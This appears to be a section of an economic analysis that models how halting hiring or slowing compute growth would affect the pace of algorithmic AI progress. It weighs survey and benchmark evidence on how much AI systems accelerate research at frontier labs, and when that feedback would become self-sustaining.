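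Ending chip purchases would be much worse. *GATE* assumes that the stock of compute loses about 30% a year to wear and obsolescence. The physical loss should be smaller, because obsolete chips still work. But if a company did lose 30% of its compute each year and replaced none of it, research effort would shrink by about 21% a year. With no parallelisation penalty, efficiency could then rise only about another sixfold, however long research continued. Heninger's slower exponential trend is therefore more likely if budgets grow slowly or stay flat, and a winter would require companies to cut them.

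### How fast progress slows

In the Jones model, λ is the exponent for the parallelisation penalty and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Algorithmic efficiency grows at a log rate g, which itself changes like this:

d(ln g)/dt = λ × (growth in effort) − βg

Growth in effort pushes the pace of progress up, and the using up of easy ideas pushes it down. If all research effort is frozen, only the second term is left, and d(ln g)/dt = −βg. Multiplying both sides by g gives dg/dt = −βg². This means that 1/g rises by β every year, so:

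g(t) = g₀ / (1 + βg₀t)

Here g₀ is the growth rate at the moment of the freeze, which is 1.10 for progress of 3x a year. If β is 1, g falls to 0.52 after one year and 0.26 after three, so progress slows to 1.7x and then 1.3x a year. If β is 0.3, progress is still 2.3x a year after one year and 1.7x after three.

If research effort stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop, because the same people with the same chips would keep finding improvements. When β is 1, they would add the same absolute amount of efficiency every year, so the percentage gain would shrink. Starting from a level of 100, efficiency would reach about 210 after one year, 320 after two and 430 after three. Over ten years, it would rise 12-fold with β at 1 and about 130-fold with β at 0.3, compared with 59,000-fold if it kept growing at 3x a year.

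Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern "fizzling out". It occurs whenever β is above zero.

Progress that starts at 10x a year would slow in a similar way. Earlier figures implied a return to research of about 2 at that pace, so β can't be above 0.5 unless λ is above 1. With β at 0.5, freezing research effort would slow progress from 10x a year to 2.9x a year after one year and 1.7x a year after three. Faster progress uses up the available ideas sooner, so a higher starting pace loses much of its advantage within a few years.

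If effort keeps growing more slowly, g approaches a new long-run rate, g*, instead of zero:

g(t) = g* / (1 + (g*/g₀ − 1) × e^(−βg*t))

The gap between g and g* roughly halves every 0.69/(βg*) years. If hiring stops and labour has a weight of one third, the gap halves in about ten months when β is 1 and in 2.8 years when β is 0.3. The next table uses the same weight and again starts from steady progress of 3x a year. Each figure is the annual pace at that moment.

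| Case | After 1 year, β = 1 | After 1 year, β = 0.3 | After 3 years, β = 1 | After 3 years, β = 0.3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring stops, compute keeps growing | 2.5x | 2.8x | 2.3x | 2.6x | 2.3x |
| Compute stops growing, hiring continues | 1.9x | 2.4x | 1.5x | 1.9x | 1.3x |
| Growth in both halves | 2.2x | 2.6x | 1.8x | 2.2x | 1.7x |
| Growth in both stops | 1.7x | 2.3x | 1.3x | 1.7x | 1x |

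The value of β is not well known. If the return to research is about 1, a β of 1 means almost no parallelisation penalty, while a β of 0.3 means a heavy one. A heavy penalty makes a slowdown more gradual, because the researchers a company does not hire would have added less in their first years.

If hiring stopped completely, efficiency would rise 16- to 20-fold over three years instead of 27-fold. At 3x a year, that is a delay of 3 to 6 months. With a labour weight of 0.8, the delay would be 8 to 16 months. In both cases, the loss over three years is much smaller than one might expect from the long-run growth rates, though it keeps growing.

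### A forecast for slower compute growth

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked how slower compute growth would affect AI capabilities. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

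In their main model, task length depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency follows the Jones equation with experimental compute as the only input. They leave out human and AI labour, on the assumption that compute is the main constraint. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at a log rate c, then:

growth in task length = ε × (1 + λ/β) × c

ε is the percentage by which task length rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Compute counts twice, once because it trains a larger model and once because it pays for experiments that improve the algorithms. Task length and compute had both grown at steady rates, so Whitfill and colleagues inferred that ε was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of task length.

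They tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because the models in each family differ in size but use nearly the same training methods. They estimated ε at about 0.45, which means that with ten times the compute, models can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted both families well, but it flattened somewhat for the largest models. Two families are also little evidence for a forecast that reaches into the 2030s. The same data imply algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year including post-training, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x.

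Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as The Information reported them in September 2025. In the forecast, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems would then complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% success on those tasks seven years later than the past trend implied. Longer tasks and higher reliability are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute has slowed. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall as models got larger, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

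The forecast's dates are no longer a good guide, because OpenAI has since raised its compute plans and METR has measured faster growth in task length. The forecast is more useful for showing how a modest slowdown delays a distant milestone by years.

An appendix adds human researchers to the model, giving labour a weight of about two thirds in research effort and assuming that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year. If compute growth is halved while hiring continues, the growth of task length falls by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. With the growth rates used above, 2.3x for labour and 3.7x for compute, the cut is 38%. Lowering labour's weight to one third as well brings the cut back to 45%.

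Researchers seem to make little difference in this result, partly because it concerns task length. Slower compute growth directly reduces the size of training runs, regardless of hiring. For algorithmic progress alone, the appendix's weight and staff growth imply a cut of only about 29% if compute had been growing 3.7x a year.

If hiring stopped while training and experimental compute both kept growing 3.7x a year, the same equation implies that task length would grow 11% more slowly with a labour weight of one third, and 29% more slowly with a weight of 0.8. Growth in AI capabilities would slow much less than algorithmic progress, because companies could still train larger models.

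Whitfill and colleagues ignore how long progress takes to adjust because, they argue, compute is growing so fast that the gap between the current and long-run rates of progress halves within months, and only slightly more slowly during a slowdown. With effort growing 3.2x a year, the gap halves in about seven months if λ is 1, meaning there is no parallelisation penalty. With the λ of 0.4 from *GATE*, it takes 18 months, and if growth in effort then halves, it takes three years. If the parallelisation penalty is strong, a good part of the forecast delay would therefore occur later.

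### What researchers could find with less compute

Barnett's paper suggests that limits on compute might slow algorithmic progress less than the tables above imply. He examined 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute went into the experiments in each original paper. About half of the methods could still have been developed with only the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no arithmetic to develop, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

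Counting algorithmic methods doesn't show how much each one contributed to progress. The Transformer's inventors developed it on a single machine with eight chips, but Gundlach and colleagues found that most of its benefit appears only in much larger models. A cap on computing power could therefore have allowed the discovery and still prevented most of the gain.

Barnett also counts only published experiments, so his totals leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing of whether a method still helps in larger models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of their methods secret, and those may have taken more compute to develop.

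The compute used to develop new methods has also grown, at about 2.5x a year for methods that needed a significant amount. If new methods really require this growth, a company with fixed compute that can run 100 typical experiments today could run only 40 after one year and six after three. But researchers may have used more compute because they had more. Barnett expects that if compute were capped, they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different kinds of improvement.

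### Ideas waiting for compute

If some methods pay off only in larger models, companies may already know of improvements that they can't yet use. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is AI capability, T is training compute, and A is the quality of the known algorithms. When A is greater than T, better algorithms do not raise capability until there is enough compute to exploit them. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop rising at T², however good the research was.

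Suppose companies know of methods whose benefits will keep growing until training compute is 50 times what it is today. If compute grows 3.7x a year, they would use up that backlog in three years. A hiring freeze would not affect the efficiency of released models during that time, because progress would depend entirely on compute. After that, the lost research would start to reduce efficiency gains. If compute stopped growing instead, progress would stop at once, even if companies doubled their research staff.

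Real methods are unlikely to behave so neatly, and many improvements help at any size. But Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that steady growth in compute, about 4.1x a year for notable models, explains more of the measured progress than new discoveries do. If they are right, the tables overstate the harm from a hiring slowdown and understate the harm from a compute slowdown.

### Fixed weights

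All the long-run figures depend on the assumption that the weights of labour and compute never change. That is reasonable for a small change in hiring, but much less so for a halt that lasts for years, because compute per researcher would rise almost fourfold every year. After three years, each researcher would have about 50 times as much compute as before, far outside the range of the data behind the weights.

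Fixed weights correspond to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. The effort figures in this table are for a scenario in which hiring stops, compute keeps growing 3.7x a year and labour starts with a weight of one third.

| σ | Effort after 1 year | Effort after 3 years | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.9x | 2.9x | Effort never exceeds 3x its starting level |
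| 1 (fixed weights) | 2.4x | 14x | Effort keeps growing 2.4x a year |
| 2 (substitutes) | 2.6x | 26x | Growth in effort approaches 3.7x a year |

If people and compute are complements, the long-run growth rate falls to zero after a hiring stop, because a fixed number of researchers eventually has more chips than it can use and adding more achieves almost nothing. If they are substitutes, the hiring stop has no lasting effect on the growth rate, because compute gradually becomes the main input. The evidence on σ is inconclusive, so the 24% fall is best read as a prediction for the first year or two.

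If research labour and compute are complements, hiring also could not make up for a stop in compute growth for long. A slowdown in either one would then become more serious the longer it lasted.

β may not be constant either. *GATE* includes a ceiling on software efficiency, and growth slows in proportion to the remaining distance from it, measured in logarithms. If the ceiling were 1,000 times today's efficiency, progress would have lost about half its pace to the ceiling alone by the time efficiency had risen 30-fold. At 3x a year, a 30-fold rise takes about three years. An analyst who saw progress slow after a hiring stop could then blame the missing researchers for a slowdown that would have happened anyway.

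### Delayed effects

A hiring stop would take time to affect new models. Whitfill and colleagues note that their theory leaves out the time between getting more compute, improving the algorithms and releasing a model. Hiring involves a similar delay. If a new researcher needs six months to become useful and a new method needs another six to reach a released model, nobody outside the company would see the effect of a hiring stop for at least a year.

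Recent hires would also keep gaining experience. If researchers again contribute half as much in their first year as they do later, and hiring stopped after growth of 2.3x a year, quality-adjusted headcount would grow 1.4x over the next year. Senior researchers would also get back the time they had spent on interviews and training. These one-time gains could hide much of the effect of a hiring stop in its first year.

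A small slowdown would be hard to detect even after these delays, because progress comes in uneven steps. Josephson quotes Amodei as saying that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and very occasionally 10x. Progress of 3x a year equals about six gains of 1.2x, and progress of 2.3x equals between four and five. In the long run, a hiring stop would therefore mean one or two fewer small discoveries a year, and a single 10x discovery would hide that loss for several years.

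## Whether AI systems can replace growth in human headcount

If AI systems contributed nothing to research, algorithmic progress would eventually slow from 3x to about 2.3x a year after companies stopped hiring. By 2026, AI systems were already contributing a good deal. If their contribution grows fast enough, a company could stop hiring without slowing its progress.

### Two ways AI adds to research labour

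AI can make a company's existing researchers more productive. Someone who used to spend a day writing the code for an experiment can now describe it to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on its own, and check the result an hour later. If this multiplies each researcher's output by m, then:

effective labour = number of researchers × m

Headcount leaves out m, the amount of labour per person. While m is constant, headcount and labour grow at the same rate. But if headcount and m both double in a year, labour quadruples, and measuring headcount alone would capture only a doubling.

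AI can also work as an additional researcher, paid for in compute. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a task on which AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap for about $18,000, while two people closed 23% of it in a week. Headcounts don't include such agents, and their cost appears in the compute budget, where an outsider can easily mistake it for spending on experiments.

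Counting agents as staff would not solve the problem. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026, when Anthropic had about 5,000 employees, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees, but also that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If those hours include the waiting, agents did only 1.2 hours of active work for each hour an employee worked.

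### What staff report about themselves

In the broadest survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April about their use of AI. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondents reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's *Featured Research* gives reason to doubt the size of this effect.

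METR asked about value because time savings can overstate how much AI helps. A researcher may spend an hour using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but without AI they would never have built it. In a separate analysis of work by seven of its technical staff in January 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code made the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times as fast, but the analyst believed their true productivity gain was substantially lower. If a task takes up a tenth of the week, doing it ten times as fast makes the whole week's work only about 1.1 times as fast.

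Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In March 2026 the company polled 130 of its research staff, and gentic.news gives the median answer as about 4x the output with Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. By October, employees using the most capable internal model reported an average gain of around 12x, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered those answers, which came from informal Slack polls, very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the whole company's.

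METR had already criticised the framing, sample size and answer choices of Anthropic's internal surveys in a May 2026 review. Experiments would be better than surveys, but they have become hard to run. A 2025 METR trial found that AI made experienced programmers slower, and METR had trouble with selection effects when it tried to update the result. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

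Counts of lines of code also don't show whether AI systems can replace growth in headcount. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck at the company.

### Measures of automation at the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic describes the AI as "leading", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

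By this measure Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack, and that no measured area had reached AL5.

The 26% refers to work that Claude leads, not to a quarter of the research staff. If those tasks used to take up 26% of researchers' time and now took none, the researchers could do 1.35 times as much of everything (1 divided by 0.74). In reality, they still supervise those tasks, which lowers the gain, but they also get help with the rest, which raises it.

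OpenAI's figures measure spending. The share of its research compute used for internal coding rose a hundredfold, but OpenAI did not give the starting share, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Epoch AI has also found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI researchers was doubling about every month. This pace can't last long, because a researcher whose agents cost $100 a month would be spending about $400,000 a month a year later. These figures show how quickly researchers are adopting agents, but a company can spend a hundred times as much on agents without getting a hundred times as much research from them.

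### Whether progress has sped up

The most useful evidence would be a change in the pace of progress itself. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI, though this did not rule out a smaller effect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi cites the Claude Opus 5.5 documentation from the same month as the source for a speed-up of at least 1.5x.

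METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives a newer and more independent estimate. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined training compute, staffing data and benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR measured capability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x).

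METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Faster hiring is also unlikely to explain it, because Anthropic's total staff grew about 2.7x a year both before and after October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR's assessment and Anthropic's September finding therefore agree more closely than their headlines suggest.

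The result depends heavily on the method, though. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR included other companies' models. Leaving out unreleased models also lowers it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published 1.7x with its Haiku 5.5 model, before METR added newer models. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

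Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

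Doubling the growth of capability would also require much more than doubling algorithmic progress, because compute contributes to capability too. If algorithmic progress had been 3x a year and training compute was growing 5x a year, their combined log rate was 2.71. Multiplying that by 1.9 gives 5.15, and subtracting the unchanged 1.61 for compute leaves 3.54, or algorithmic progress of about 34x a year. With the 1.4x estimate, the same calculation gives 9x. A rise from 3x to 9x in about a year is already remarkable, and 34x is hard to believe without better evidence than a benchmark index.

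### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in human labour or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires a product of three numbers to exceed 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per log unit of efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1. They estimate from data on past models that the Epoch index rises about 6.5 points when the logarithm of training compute rises by 1, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The middle number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

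Suppose researchers find a method that raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%, and the next model scores 0.065 points higher as a result. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort rises by about 1%. With a return of 1, this eventually raises efficiency by another 1%, so each gain leads to another of the same size. If each point raised effort by less, each gain would be smaller than the last and the process would die out.

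The estimate of the actual effect compares two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research productivity rose 4x over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff survey suggests, each point added about 9%. At that rate, each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain about 56% as large, so an initial gain of 1% eventually grows to about 2.3%.

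Two of the numbers behind this comparison are doubtful, and correcting them has opposite effects. If the return to research is 2, which fits recent figures better than 1, the threshold falls to just under 8%, and the estimated 9% exceeds it. But the 9% comes from counting a gain in people's output as a gain in all research effort, including experiments. If labour has a weight of one third, a 4x gain for researchers raises research effort only 1.6x, or 2.9% per point, which is well below either threshold even before allowing for exaggeration in the survey.

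Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to estimate the effect:

gain per point = γ × share of research spending that goes on running AI

Here γ measures the value of a better model relative to more copies of the old one. Estimates from 2023 imply that one index point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies. A company would then have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold, or at least a quarter if the return is 2. The estimates are old and combine two studies of different tasks, but they suggest why the share OpenAI spends on running AI, which it has not disclosed, matters so much.

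The effect per point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current effect. They don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

### Why a lower value can still make up for slower hiring

The threshold applies when headcount and compute both stop growing. If a company only stops hiring, AI systems have much less lost growth to make up for, because its compute continues to grow.

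In the earlier case, labour grows 2.3x a year and experimental compute grows 3.7x. Labour growth adds 0.28 to the yearly log growth of research effort, so AI has to add the same amount to replace it. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year and training compute grows 5x, the index rises by 6.5 × 2.71, or about 17.6 points a year. Each point therefore needs to raise research effort by about 1.6%, a tenth of the threshold.

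The table shows the pace at which progress would settle if hiring stopped and compute continued to grow. The estimates spread each reported productivity gain over the same 16 index points and include the feedback from better algorithms to better AI.

| Gain in research effort per point | Basis | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No help from AI | 2.3x a year |
| 0.7% | METR's survey, 1.4x | 2.6x a year |
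| 1.4% | METR's survey, 2x | 2.9x a year |
| 2.9% | Anthropic's survey, 4x | 3.9x a year |
| 9% | The same 4x applied to all research effort | 40x a year |

At the top of METR's range, AI would make up for nearly all the missing hires. The figure in the last row is probably far too high, because it assumes that the survey was accurate and that AI helps experiments as much as it helps people. It is similar to the 34x that METR's central estimate implies if taken literally, but both figures may be too high.

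These results hold only if AI keeps improving researchers' productivity every year. A one-time gain of 4x replaces about 20 months of headcount growth at 2.3x a year, and a gain of 1.4x to 2x replaces 5 to 10 months. To make up for three years without hiring, AI would have to make each researcher 12 times as productive as at the start. If it did, effective labour would grow as fast relative to compute as it would have with hiring, so it would matter less how well researchers and compute substitute for each other.

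No frontier company has stopped hiring to test whether AI can replace headcount growth. At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27% of new technical hires to 9%, according to a company report described in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. About a third of machine-learning managers said in April 2026 that they were hiring less because of AI, but technical hiring still grew overall. So far AI seems to have replaced some beginners but not headcount growth, and a field that trains fewer beginners will later have fewer experienced researchers.

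### What stays scarce if AI does the coding

If coding took up 40% of researchers' time and AI reduced that to zero, they could do 1.67 times as much work. With a labour weight of one third, research effort would rise by a factor of only 1.19. Further improvements in coding would add nothing, because people would still have to decide what to test and wait for experiments to finish.

Anthropic regards research taste as the main advantage people still have. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, even though Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment faster than any person. But the advantage is shrinking in at least one respect. When Anthropic compared choices about what to do next in research sessions, its best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April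 2026. Choosing the next step is much easier than choosing a research programme, because someone has already picked the problem and the result often arrives within hours.

Other evidence on taste is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), who found that experts rated AI research ideas highly compared with ideas from people. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who had AI attempt research autonomously and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. If AI matched the best human taste, the gain could be large, since researchers surveyed for the AI Futures Model expected progress to be 3.7 times as fast with top taste as with median taste.

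AI may also improve only the parts of model training that are easy to check, such as the speed of a piece of code. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, 50 in a part that AI can improve and 50 in a part that it can't. If AI makes the first part ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55, a gain of 1.8x. Further work on that part can't bring the gain above 2x. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", because progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the rest.

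METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, having changed its mind several times during the assessment.

Experimental compute remains the hardest input to replace, because agents use it too. Suppose a company moves 20% of its experimental chips to running agents. If experiments have a weight of two thirds, research effort falls by about 14%, and the agents have to raise the effective labour of the staff by 56% to make up for it. If the company moves another 20% of the original chips, they have to raise it to 2.8 times its original level. A company can therefore replace new researchers with agents fairly easily at first, but each further replacement takes more chips away from the experiments the agents would run.
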